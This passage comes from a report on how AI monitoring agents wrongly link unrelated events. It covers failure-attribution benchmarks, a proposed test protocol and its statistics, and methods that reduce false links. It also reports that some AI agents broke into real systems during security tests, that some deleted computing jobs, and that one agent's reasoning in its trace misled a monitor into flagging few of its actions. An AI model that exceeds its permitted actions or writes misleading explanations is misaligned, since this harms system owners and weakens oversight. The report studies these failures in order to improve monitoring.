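| GPT-4o, better reading method | 53% | 54% | 20% | 8% |
| *FALAT*, best results | 68% | 73% | 46% | 29% |

The comparison is approximate because the GPT-4o figures average tests with and without the correct answer to the original task. Even so, GPT-4o was barely better than guessing at finding the right step in the algorithm-designed teams' runs, which had at most ten steps. Its accuracy fell to nearly zero on the hand-built team's longest runs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

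GPT-4o's wrong answers were often fairly close. When it read the hand-built team's traces all at once, it named a step within five of the right one in 43% of cases, though a random guess in a 30-step run would do so about a third of the time. A nearby wrong step could be a consequence of the real error or unrelated to it, and only an unrelated step would be a false link.

*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports even higher overall accuracy, at 72.3% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 50.0% for identifying the step. Its method limits irrelevant details before a model looks for the cause, which improved GPT-5's step accuracy by 13.6 percentage points. Unrelated events may have been misleading the model, but the improvement could also have come from the shorter trace being easier to read.

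Newer models alone did not solve the problem. In *ReCast* (2026), three models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna, read traces one step at a time and found the failing step in 11% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the test. None of the three was among the strongest models at the end of the year. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) examines whether models are unable to find the failing step or have the right information internally but don't report it.

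A monitor that often misjudges individual failures may still be useful for finding patterns. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three reading methods, and across all the hand-built team's failures, each method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. That was the web-browsing agent, and a monitor that blamed it for every failure would also have identified it.

### How Anthropic monitors its own agents

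In an April 2026 report on the risks of its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic describes two monitors for the agents its staff use. Both are based on Claude Opus 4.6 and read records after the agents have acted. One flagged 1.2% of the traffic it read. The other flagged 1%, and a second stage discards 95% of those flags. Researchers also review about 50 runs a week by hand.

If the second monitor read a million records, it would flag about 10,000, and about 500 would remain after filtering. The 1% is the share of all records that were flagged. The false-alarm rate is unknown because the report does not give the number of flagged records that were harmless, but it would be close to 1% if nearly all the traffic was harmless.

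Filtering can also remove real problems. Mythos Preview twice deleted many computing jobs by accident. The monitors flagged both incidents, but the second stage filtered them out, probably because it focuses on more dangerous behaviour.

In another case, described in the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an agent outside the monitoring system deleted many jobs, and staff noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because there is no record of the agent's actions.

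Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags on faulty training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. A false-alarm rate calculated from such verdicts would be too high.

In September 2026, Anthropic described a much larger search. Its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. To look for similar incidents, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the scan flagged. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Even a 0.1% false-alarm rate in Claude's review would have produced about 9,200 false alarms, but Anthropic does not report the actual number.

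The same investigation changed Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July, the company had said that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that they were. Researchers later tested this explanation by editing the evidence shown to the model and restarting it from points in the trace.

In the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model's stated belief about whether the systems were real appeared alongside the attack but explained less of it than Anthropic had first thought. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's statements.

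The model's explanation also misled a monitor. When Anthropic tested part of its monitoring system on this incident, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 flagged only about 1% of the actions. It flagged about 50% when the model's reasoning was removed. A monitor can therefore repeat a false causal claim that the agent wrote into the trace. If the shop's agent had blamed the slow lookup for its wrong answer, a monitor might well have agreed.

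### Joining events from different sessions

Some monitors also look for links between separate sessions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that analyses a rolling window of business customers' traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen passwords or attempts to develop cyberattacks. The system can correlate activity across time and accounts, because sophisticated attackers may split their work between many sessions. According to The Stack, a technology news site, an Anthropic employee said the company and OpenAI both favoured monitoring across requests because unusual activity is much easier to detect over hours or days.

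Comparing sessions multiplies coincidences, just as comparing alerts does. Suppose a company's agents run 1,000 sessions a day, and ten of them contain something odd for unrelated reasons. Those ten form 45 pairs. Over 30 days, the period for which Anthropic began keeping data with its Fable 5 model, the 300 odd sessions form 44,850 pairs. If one unrelated pair in 1,000 looks connected by chance, perhaps because both sessions used the same uncommon tool, a monitor that compares all 300 sessions will find about 45 such pairs, while one that compares only sessions from the same day will find one or two over the month.

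The risk of a false link depends on what connects the sessions. On a support page, Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. Hundreds of nearly identical prompts are very unlikely to be a coincidence, but two different oddities on separate accounts in the same afternoon are much weaker evidence of a single attack.

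In the system for business customers, the customer's staff review flags, confirm real misuse and clear false positives. Anthropic gives no error rates for this system. A false link between two sessions may be harder for these reviewers to catch than a false alarm, because they will find something odd in each session. They also need to check whether anything other than the monitor's report connects the two.

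## How could a monitoring agent be tested for this error?

A test for false links needs pairs of anomalies that the testers know are unrelated, mixed with pairs that are linked. The protocol proposed here combines useful parts of several published tests, but nobody has yet tried it as a whole.

Edge Delta's *RCA Bench* (2026) comes fairly close to testing for this error. It gives a model the records of a failure and dozens of recent code changes, and the model has to name the change that caused the failure. Edge Delta, which sells AI agents for this kind of work, plants an unrelated deployment near the start of the failure. In eight of the 36 incidents, no code change caused the failure, so the right answer is "none". Each model attempted every incident three times. On those eight incidents, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and several other models got all 24 attempts right, while Claude Haiku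 4.5 got seven right and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got six.

The best current models can therefore avoid blaming a deployment that merely coincided with a failure, at least in this test. But even if the 24 attempts were independent, a perfect score would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 12%. The test also covers only links between a failure and a code change, while a monitor can link any two things it notices.

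### Six kinds of case

Suppose the testers have a copy of an online shop. X is a slowdown in the product database, and Y is a restart of the search service. One setting controls whether search reads the product list from the database or from its own stored copy. If search reads from the database, it restarts when the database is slow.

| Case | What the testers do | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
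| X only | Slow the database while search uses its stored copy | Only the database has a problem |
| Y only | Restart search | Only search has a problem |
| X causes Y | Slow the database while search depends on it | The slow database caused the restart |
| Common cause | Fill the memory of a machine that runs both | The memory shortage caused both |
| Coincidence | Slow the database, and separately restart search while it uses its stored copy | The two are unrelated |
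| Neither | Leave the system alone | Nothing went wrong |

The testers should match the three cases that contain both anomalies closely enough that a chart of database speed and search restarts looks much the same in each. The monitor then has to find out why search restarted. The search log might contain a failed database query if the database slowdown caused the restart, and an operator's restart command if the two coincided.

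The coincidences give the monitor's false-link rate, and the cases in which X causes Y show how many real links it finds. The "neither" cases are no-fault controls, like the clean traces in AgentChaosBench. The cases with only one anomaly show whether the monitor notices X and Y at all, since it can't link an event it has missed.

Injected faults sometimes fail to take effect, so *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that repair computer networks, checks the network after each injection. Testers also need to delete any traces the injection software leaves in the records, as *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) does in its collection of test failures. Otherwise, a monitor could recognise an artificial fault by the name of the program that produced it.

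### Setting the times at random

Testers can be confident that event X did not cause event Y if a random number generator chose their times independently before the run began and the system gives X no way to affect Y. But in a one-hour run, X and Y would fall within five minutes of each other only about 16% of the time, so collecting 200 such coincidences would take about 1,250 runs.

Choosing the gap between unlinked events at random from a list of gaps that the testers measured beforehand in the linked cases takes less work. The gaps should match because if search always restarted 90 seconds after the database slowed when the two were linked, and after some other interval when they were not, a monitor could get every case right from the timing alone.

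Testing one monitor on 200 cases of each of the six kinds would take about five days and cost about $330, based on the experiments by Tseng and colleagues, in which a run took about six minutes on a single workstation and 600 runs cost about $165. A more expensive model could cost several times as much.

### Cases that nobody could answer

An injected link may leave no evidence in the records. A monitor that fails to report such a link has not made a mistake, so testers need a way to identify these cases. *TraceBench* (Bendinelli, Dox and Holz, 2026) provides a good model.

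TraceBench simulates three simple mechanical systems, including a bouncing ball. One property of the system, such as gravity or the ball's bounciness, may change partway through a simulation. An AI agent reads the measurements and names the property that changed, or answers "no parameter change". Bendinelli and colleagues included simulations without a change so that agents could not assume there always was one.

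Some changes are impossible to identify. If the ball becomes bouncier after its last bounce, its path stays the same. If it becomes bouncier before its first bounce, the path is the same as if the ball had always been that bouncy. Once the ball is at rest, a change in its mass and a change in gravity can produce the same measurements.

To find the first two kinds, the researchers simulated each case twice more, once without the change and once with the new value throughout. They then calculated a ratio for each measurement:

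R = (typical difference between the two paths) / (typical measurement noise)

They kept a case only if R was above 2 for at least one measurement in both comparisons. For changes that resemble each other, like those in mass and gravity, they wrote separate rules for each system. They also kept a case without a change only if at least two different changes to the same starting conditions had passed the filter. This stopped agents from recognising such cases by their starting conditions.

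The following accuracies are for agents that answered directly. Guessing would be right about 19% of the time. The high-noise cases had four times as much measurement noise.

| Model | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.3% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 56.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 29.3% | 30.0% |

These figures combine all the possible answers. The paper doesn't state a separate error rate for the cases without a change, and shows them separately only in charts of which answers agents confused. With low noise, GPT-5.5 got all 50 bouncing-ball cases right, so it never invented a change there, but it made ten mistakes in the 100 cases from the other two systems. If all the answers were about equally common, roughly 28 of the 150 cases had no change, and GPT-5.5 could have invented a change in anywhere from none to about a third of them.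 An overall accuracy of 93% is therefore a poor measure of how often a model invents a cause.

When the researchers removed the system description and the names of the measurements, GPT-5.5's accuracy with high noise fell from 83.3% to 51.3%. A fair test should therefore give a monitor the documents an engineer would have.

TraceBench never includes two events at once, so it can't measure false links between them. But the same filter would work for the shop. Testers could run each case twice with identical timing, once with search depending on the database and once with search independent of it. If the records from the two runs differ by less than twice the normal variation between runs, no monitor could reliably tell whether the events were linked.

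The testers should move these cases to a separate set rather than discard them, because real incidents often can't be explained from the available records. In that set the right answer is "cannot tell". *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) scored this kind of answer using official investigations of accidents and vehicle defects. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right cause in 84% of all the cases, but it also marked as solved 17 of the 41 cases in which investigators had left the cause undetermined.

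### Changing one thing at a time

A single false-link rate would not show which conditions produce false links. Testers can vary the time between X and Y, which comes first, how many harmless distractors surround them, how plausible a link would sound, and whether the log is in time order or grouped by service. Three gaps, two orders of events, three numbers of distractors, two levels of plausibility and two layouts make 72 combinations, so 200 coincidences would give an average of fewer than three per combination. It is more efficient to take one case and produce versions that differ in a single respect.

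Testers can easily vary how plausible a causal link seems by changing names. An innocent deployment could alter "search ranking" in one version and "staff canteen menu" in another. The effect on the agent is hard to predict. In the useless-medicine task, Carro and colleagues found that models rated invented treatments for invented diseases at least as highly as familiar ones, so an implausible or meaningless name may do little to prevent the error.

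The wording of the request can matter even more. Tseng and colleagues gave three agents 72 healthy networks, each with a ticket reporting a nonexistent fault. When the tickets used technical language, the agents reported a fault in 24%, 16% and 11% of the runs they completed. In those runs, they usually established that the reported symptom was absent, then kept looking until they found a harmless oddity to present as the cause.

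The researchers then rewrote the tickets in several styles. The results for Claude Code show how much the style mattered:

| Style of the false ticket | Completed runs that reported a fault | Runs with no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of the cause | 7% | 17% |
| Unsure of the cause | 51% | 43% |
| Unsure, with no device names or addresses | 74% | 49% |

The other two agents also did worse with vague tickets, but the change was smaller. A vague complaint gives an agent no specific claim to check and reject. A monitor that receives no ticket may face a similar difficulty, so the protocol should include runs that begin with "check whether anything is wrong" as well as runs that begin with a specific question.

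The last column shows why unanswered runs should be counted separately. With the vaguest tickets, only about 13% of Claude Code's runs ended with the correct answer that nothing was wrong. A monitor could appear to make few false links because it ran out of time in the difficult cases.

### The time-shift test

When a monitor falsely links two events, testers can find out whether the timing was responsible by changing when one of the events occurs.

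Suppose a database slows at 14:00 and a search service restarts at 14:02 for an unrelated reason. The monitor reads the log and reports that the database caused the restart. Testers then move the restart to 17:02, along with the failed searches, alerts and anything else it caused, and give the edited log to the monitor in a new session. If the monitor no longer blames the database, it probably made the original claim because the two events were close together in time.

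One changed answer is weak evidence, however, because models often change their answers anyway, as DeepSeek-v4-pro did when researchers repeated the AgentChaosBench test. The testers therefore need a control, in which they leave X and Y alone and move some harmless event Z by three hours. The results for 200 coincidences might look like this:

| Version of the log | Reported links between X and Y |
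|---|---|
| Original | 80 |
| Y moved by three hours | 20 |
| Z moved by three hours | 78 |

Moving Z made almost no difference, but moving Y removed about three-quarters of the false links, so those links depended on timing. The 20 that remained must have had another basis, such as similar wording in the two alerts.

Testers should move the restart to a time with similar traffic, because a restart at a quiet hour would affect fewer customers and might look less important. They should also use this test only when the two events are unrelated. If the slow database really caused the restart, moving the restart would leave it unexplained and the failed query without its effect.

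For linked pairs, testers can remove evidence instead. Bi and colleagues took cases with an established cause and deleted the facts that supported the conclusion. As a control, they deleted the same number of other facts. A model that relied on the evidence should have declared far fewer cases solved when the supporting facts were missing. The share of cases that Gemini 3.8 Flash declared solved was only 7 percentage points lower than in the control. For a small model the researchers had trained to judge when a case was ready to close, the share was 26 points lower. Both figures may be too small, because some of the deleted facts may have appeared elsewhere in the file.

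A monitor can be right to treat timing as evidence of a causal link. As calculated earlier, a change shortly before a failure is much stronger evidence on a system that seldom changes than on a busy one. The testers could place the same pair of events in a quiet log and in a busy one. A monitor that was equally sure of a link in both would be ignoring this difference.

### What to ask the monitor

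The monitor should write its usual report before the testers ask about X and Y, because asking about them suggests that the two are connected. The testers can then ask it to assign probabilities that add up to 100% to four explanations: X caused Y, Y caused X, something else caused both, or they are unrelated.

This format avoids the problem with the one-sided scale in the medicine task. Carro and colleagues themselves suggest trying yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers. Probabilities have the further advantage of separating a confident false link from a hesitant one. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct explanation and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. These are the scores for four possible answers when X and Y are unrelated:

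| Answer | X caused Y | Y caused X | Common cause | Unrelated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident false link | 90% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 1.71 |
| Even split | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.75 |
| Hesitant false link | 40% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 0.70 |
| Correct | 10% | 5% | 5% | 80% | 0.06 |

The monitor should also choose a final verdict from the same four explanations or "cannot tell". An even split of probabilities can't replace "cannot tell", because it could result from either a lack of useful evidence in the records or strong evidence on both sides.

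Testers need to decide in advance how to count "cannot tell" answers. Suppose a monitor reports a link in 80 of 200 coincidences, calls 90 unrelated and answers "cannot tell" for the other 30. Its false-link rate is 40% if the undecided cases are included and 47% if they are left out. The first figure fits the definition of the false-link rate, but testers should publish the number of undecided cases beside it.

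### Calculating the error rates

Suppose a monitor examines 200 linked pairs and 200 coincidences, with the following results:

| | Reported as linked | Not reported as linked |
|---|---|---|
| 200 linked pairs | 170 | 30 |
| 200 coincidences | 80 | 120 |

The hit rate, the share of real links that the monitor reports, is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 89%. The false-link rate is 40%, with an interval of 33% to 47%.

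Signal detection theory, which the experiment with students and circles also used, turns these rates into two separate measures. The first is sensitivity, or d′, which describes how well the monitor can tell linked pairs from coincidences:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-link rate) = 1.04 − (−0.25) = 1.29

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A monitor that guessed would have a d′ of 0. The confidence interval for this monitor's d′ is 1.01 to 1.57.

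The other measure is bias, or c, which shows whether the monitor leans towards reporting links:

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-link rate)] / 2 = −(1.04 − 0.25) / 2 = −0.39

A negative value means the monitor leans towards reporting a link. The interval, −0.53 to −0.25, excludes zero, so chance is very unlikely to explain this bias. With the same sensitivity and no bias, the monitor would report 74% of the real links and 26% of the coincidences.

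Half of the pairs in this test were linked, but in use the proportion could be far lower. If 2% of co-timed pairs are linked, then 10,000 pairs will include 200 real links and 9,800 coincidences. The monitor will report 170 of the real links and 3,920 of the coincidences, so about 4% of the links it reports will be right. Uncertainty in the rates at which it reports real links and coincidences gives an interval of 3.5% to 4.9%, but the assumed proportion of linked pairs affects the result more. About 2% of reported links would be right if the true proportion were 1%, and about 19% if it were 10%.

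Suppose 2% of co-timed pairs are causally linked and a monitor detects 85% of those links. For half of its reported links to be right, it could wrongly link only about 1.7% of the coincidental pairs. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor meets this limit, testers would need at least 172 coincidental pairs with no false links. Edge Delta's test included only eight incidents that no code change had caused, which is far too few.

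The monitor would have to become better at telling linked pairs from unlinked ones, because just making it more cautious would not solve the problem. With a d′ of 1.29 and 2% of pairs linked, a monitor cautious enough to minimize its total errors would report less than 1% of the real links.

All these intervals assume 400 independent cases. If the 200 coincidences were really 20 scenarios that the monitor attempted ten times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same scenario, they would provide only as much information as about 36 independent cases. The interval for the false-link rate would then widen to roughly 24% to 56%. New scenarios are therefore more valuable than repeated attempts, although a few repeats are useful for measuring how consistent the monitor is.

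### Scoring written reports

These calculations also assume that the testers know what each report claims. That is simple for a multiple-choice verdict but harder for ordinary prose. "The database caused search to restart" is clearly a causal claim. "Search restarted after the database slowed down" gives only the order of events, but many readers would take it as an explanation. The scoring rules should have a separate category for implied causal claims, and the testers should decide before the test whether to count them in the false-link rate.

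A language model can act as a judge that identifies what each report claims, and a simple program can then compare those claims with the truth. The judge should not be told the type of case, because if it knew that two events were unrelated, it might read an ambiguous sentence more harshly.

Models may also favour their own writing. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a study of software faults in self-driving heavy vehicles, used judges from two model families. One judge, Claude Sonnet 5, had also written the explanations under review, so the study reports the two judges' ratings separately. It also compares both judges with human experts who rated the same 60 items. The researchers fixed their analysis plan before anyone began rating.

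Even a good judge makes mistakes, and these can distort the false-link rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct for them. People first label a sample of reports, which shows how often the judge recognises a causal claim when there is one (q₁) and how often it correctly finds none (q₀). If p is the share of reports in which the judge found a claim, the corrected share is:

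(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge correctly classified 95 of 100 reports that claimed a link and 90 of 100 that did not. If it found a link in 80 of the 200 reports on coincidences, the corrected false-link rate is (0.40 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 35%. The interval is now 25% to 44%, wider because it includes the uncertainty about the judge's accuracy.

The same judge would be almost useless for testing a very good monitor. If the monitor made a false link in 1% of its reports, the judge would find links in about 11% of them, nearly all by mistake. People would then have to read every report in which the judge found a link, and a sample of the others.

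The correction is valid only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in the labelled sample and in the test. The labelled reports should therefore come from the same monitor and include both linked pairs and coincidences. At least two people should label them independently, since they may disagree about sentences like "search restarted after the database slowed down".

### Ways the test could mislead

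Events that the testers consider unrelated may have a hidden connection. The slow database might delay search slightly even when search uses its stored copy, perhaps because both write to the same disk. The cases with only X help testers detect such a connection. If search never restarts in 100 of them, the chance that X causes a restart is probably below 3%. But X might also make a restart last longer, which would show up only when both events occurred. The testers should therefore compare restarts in the cases that contain both events to those in the cases that contain only Y.

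Existing collections of failures have similar problems. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* screened 542 injected failures and kept 348. It excluded 69 because something was already wrong before the fault or another fault was close by, and 56 because the fault left no evidence. The cases with another fault close by could be used to test for false links only if somebody could establish that the two faults were unrelated.

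Artificial disturbances can also be too easy to dismiss, like the short-lived ones in SREGym. Copying the types and times of changes from a company's own records would be more realistic. Edge Delta's hardest incidents suggest other complications, including unsynchronized clocks and a harmful change that takes about 40 hours to cause a failure, when every recent deployment looks more suspicious.

Agents may learn to exploit the design of a test. If every case they practise on has a cause, they will learn to name one. Even when a test includes cases without a cause, the source of a case can reveal the answer. In the collection by Bi and colleagues, most aviation cases ended without an established cause, while most cases from certain other investigators ended with one. A rule that used only the source of each case achieved a balanced accuracy of 83.0%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the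 accuracy on solved cases and the accuracy on unsolved ones, so guessing would score 50%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which read the evidence, scored 79.3%.

Testers can check for such shortcuts with a program given only the names of the two services and the time between the events. If the program does much better than guessing, they need to rebalance the cases. They should also run a version of the test in which only a few per cent of pairs are linked, and tell the monitor so. It is reasonable to report more links when expecting half of all pairs to be linked than when expecting 2%.

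A false-link rate of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how engineers would do on the same cases. Carro and colleagues had no human comparison for their medicine task, and judged earlier experiments with people too different from it to provide one. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers who use a human baseline should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the model's. The same details would matter here, because an engineer who knows the shop's software may easily recognise a coincidence that would mislead a newcomer.

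Comparing the monitor with a small group of engineers could show whether it was much better or much worse than they were, but not whether it was slightly better or worse. If engineers falsely linked 35% of 200 coincidences and the monitor 40%, the monitor's true rate could be from about 4 points lower than theirs to 14 points higher. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,500 answers from each side, or fewer if both judged the same cases.

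## What reduces false links, and at what cost?

A monitor can avoid false links by reporting fewer links overall, but it will then miss more real ones. The better methods add evidence beyond timing, such as how similar machines behaved without the suspected change.

### Comparison groups

Suppose engineers update half of a shop's servers at noon, and pages from those servers then take 40 milliseconds (ms) longer to load. Lunchtime visitors might have slowed the servers anyway, so the engineers also look at the servers without the update:

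| | Before noon | After noon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated servers | 100 ms | 140 ms | +40 ms |
| Other servers | 110 ms | 145 ms | +35 ms |

The difference-in-differences method subtracts one change from the other, which gives 40 − 35 = 5 ms. The update can account for only about 5 of the 40 ms. An engineer who looked only at the updated servers would have blamed the update for all 40. One who compared only the afternoon figures would have concluded that the update made pages faster.

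Even the 5 ms may be due to chance. If the change varies between servers with a standard deviation of 20 ms, and each group has 50 servers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 13 ms.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues built this calculation into *FUNNEL*, a tool for large web services that they first described in 2015. For each software change, the tool collects the related performance measurements, looks for shifts in them, and uses difference-in-differences to separate real effects from coincidences. In live use, its precision was 98.21%, so about one in 56 reports was wrong.

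FUNNEL was over 99.7% accurate on historical data, but this figure is less informative because a tool that never reported an effect would be 99% accurate if a change left 99% of measurements unaffected. FUNNEL also treats several changes to the same server as one combined change, so it can't identify which one caused the damage.

Difference-in-differences assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update. Nextdoor's *Catching Anomalies Early in Mobile App Releases* describes how the neighbourhood social network tries to detect problems when only 1% of users have a new version of its app. The first people to install a new version differ too much from other users for a direct comparison, so Nextdoor compares how each group's behaviour changes. This removes only differences that stay constant over time. If early adopters' use of the app always rises more at weekends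 than other users' does, a Saturday release will seem to have increased their use.

The method can also hide real damage. If the updated servers overload a database that all the servers share, both groups slow down, and the calculation subtracts much of the slowdown the update caused.

### Staged rollouts

If engineers choose at random which machines or users receive a change first, other influences, such as the time of day, should affect those with the change and those still without it about equally.

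Randomly assigned groups can still differ by chance. When a feature seems to have done harm for no clear reason, Microsoft compares the two groups on the same measurement from before the experiment. If they already differed, the feature may not be to blame. This check is quicker than repeating the experiment.

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019) describes how Netflix's software studies failures by sending some customer traffic to two temporary groups of servers and introducing a fault into only one of them. The software then tests whether the groups' measurements differ by more than chance would explain. An unrelated failure elsewhere in the company should affect both groups, so it is unlikely to look like an effect of the fault.

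A small rollout protects customers but provides little evidence. *Annual Interruption Rate as a KPI, its measurement and comparison* (2019), a paper on Microsoft's Azure, points out that engineers can only estimate the true failure rates with and without a deployment. Suppose 10 of 1,000 updated machines fail in a day, compared with 5 of 1,000 others. The updated machines failed twice as often, but if the update were harmless, at least 10 of the 15 failures would still fall on updated machines 15% of the time. With 100 failures against 50, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be less than 1 in 10,000. To get that much evidence, engineers would have to update more machines or wait longer, so a harmful update would affect more customers.

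Sometimes a change reaches every machine at once, which leaves no comparison group. Software such as CausalImpact then forecasts how a measurement would have behaved without the change and compares the forecast with what happened. *Praxium* (2026) uses this method to choose between several recent software installations instead of blaming the latest one. In each trial, the researchers made five installations, one of which caused an anomaly. If the harmful installation were equally likely to be in any position, blaming the latest would be right 20% of the time.

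The researchers ran three trials for each interval between installations, which is too few to measure an error rate. Even three correct answers out of three would be consistent with a true success rate of 37%. Praxium also looks for a cause only after a recent installation, so it could miss a fault that takes days to appear.

### Rollback as a test

Rolling back a change can be a stronger test of whether it caused a failure than the failure's timing, because engineers choose when to roll back. But they tend to do it when a problem is at its worst, and the problem may have been about to end anyway.

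*Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) shows that some software failures readily disappear without a repair. A build is an automated attempt to assemble and test a program. Of 52,610 builds that developers had rerun, 67.73% were flaky, meaning that the same build could both fail and succeed. If a developer had edited a line of code between a failed run and a successful one, the edit could easily have looked like the fix. More than 10,000 of the flaky builds needed at least two reruns before the result changed, so a second failure does not prove that a fault is permanent.

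The 67.73% figure does not apply to outages. It does not even apply to all failed builds, because developers are more likely to rerun builds they suspect are flaky. Engineers need the equivalent figure for their own service. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a deployment caused an outage, and that rolling back a harmful deployment restores the service within ten minutes 95% of the time. If 30% of outages with other causes would end by themselves within ten minutes, recovery in that time after a rollback raises the probability that the deployment was the cause to only 76%. If 2% would, the probability rises to 98%.

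If the service does not recover, the deployment is much less likely to be the cause, but it still could be. A harmful change can leave damage that a rollback doesn't repair, such as the thousands of needless access records in the Google investigation.

A rollback usually restarts the software too, and the restart may have fixed the problem. Engineers can check this by randomly choosing which machines to roll back and which to restart on the new version. They can also reapply the change to a few machines to see whether the failure returns. This gives stronger evidence but risks a second outage, and it would be reckless if the change had deleted data.

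### Ruling out impossible paths

A dependency map shows which parts of a system can affect which others. If the staff canteen's menu page shares nothing with the checkout, a monitor can rule out a change to the menu page as the cause of a checkout fault, whatever its timing. In the earlier example, 100 unrelated alert rules produced 34 coincidences a day. If only a tenth of the coinciding pairs had a possible path between them, the monitor would have to consider about three a day.

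*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM agent that searches along such a map, starting at the components that raised alerts. A language model examines one component at a time and labels it healthy, a symptom, an origin or undecided. An origin must have changed before the failure, in a way that explains it.

A conventional program tracks the labels and chooses what the model examines next. When a label changes, the program has the model reconsider the neighbouring components, so an early mistake can be corrected. The final answer includes only origins that no other origin explains.

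The researchers compared this agent with an ordinary one on 35 simulated failures, with three attempts at each. The scores below count answers an agent gave in at least two of the three attempts. They run from 0 to 100 and fall when an agent misses a root cause or names a wrong one.

| Model | Ordinary agent | Map-guided agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.6 | 86.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3 | 92.1 |

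The ordinary agent also had access to the map, so most of the improvement must have come from how the other agent used it. Putting the procedure into the ordinary agent's instructions was not enough. GPT-5.1 then consistently found only 2.9% of the root causes, and the other two models found none. This fits the earlier finding by Kim and colleagues that an agent can repeat a warning without following it.

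These scores do not measure how often either agent blamed an unrelated event. The map-guided agent considers a change only if some path connects it to the alert, which should prevent many false links. But its instructions still treat changes made just before an alert as the most likely causes, so it could wrongly blame an unrelated deployment to a connected service.

An incomplete map of which services use which can rule out the true cause. Jha and colleagues give an example in which a flash sale sends extra traffic through a gateway and a processing service to a database, which runs out of memory. The map does not show that the gateway uses the processing service. The agent investigating the failure discovers this link from failed requests in the gateway's records, traces the problem to the database and blames its lack of memory. The agent then notices that the database is receiving 30%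 more requests than normal, and follows the increase back to the sale. Restarting the database would have helped only until its memory filled again.

The agent recovered because the missing connection had left failed requests in the records. Without them, it might never have reached the sale. Long cascades are especially vulnerable to gaps in the map. If each real dependency has a 95% chance of being on the map, a cascade through three of them has only an 86% chance of appearing in full. Unless a monitor has good reason to trust the map, it should therefore treat the absence of a path as evidence against a link, not proof. Gandalf, the system Li and colleagues described, avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on such a map.

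### Checks during an investigation

*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 investigations by AI agents to find out how the agents' reasoning went wrong. The agents diagnosed faults in a test system for booking train tickets, and the researchers had mapped how each fault spread from one service to the next.

The most accurate agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the right service in 90% of cases. In those cases, it scored 0.82 out of 1 for identifying the affected services but only 0.67 for reconstructing the links between them. An agent can therefore name the right cause and still give an explanation with false or missing links.

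The researchers then classified the errors in 154 wrong diagnoses, 50 by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 104 by a Qwen model. Five of the 12 types of error could lead directly to a false link:

| Error | Possible result | Claude | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not test the connection between two services | A link with no direct evidence | 54% | 68% |
| Trusted the most conspicuous anomaly | Blame for a service that was only a victim | 42% | 33% |
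| Did not compare with normal behaviour before the incident | Blame for an oddity that was already there | 26% | 52% |
| Did not check that the cause came first | A link that the timing contradicts | 4% | 9% |
| Did not check whether other services showed the same anomaly | Blame for one service when many had the problem | 2% | 25% |

The agents rarely neglected the order of events. They were much more likely to skip testing whether one service had affected the other. Claude's most common error, in 86% of its wrong diagnoses, was misreading what a measurement meant, for instance by confusing the service that made a request with the one that received it. This tends to reverse a real link rather than create a false one.

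Lu and colleagues used their list of errors to design DiagGuard, which adds two parts to an existing agent. The first summarises the available data before the agent starts searching, so that it is less likely to overlook something. The second gives the agent a checklist at the start and makes it compare its draft answer with the evidence before it finishes.

DiagGuard raised accuracy in all 14 combinations of agent, model and test, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The largest gain was for an agent that had been right only 3.5% of the time. The smallest was two more correct answers on a set of 57 incidents. In a larger test, one agent attempted 400 incidents five times each, and its accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5%. The average cost rose from $0.09 to $0.16 per incident, which is cheap if the agent saves an engineer even a minute.

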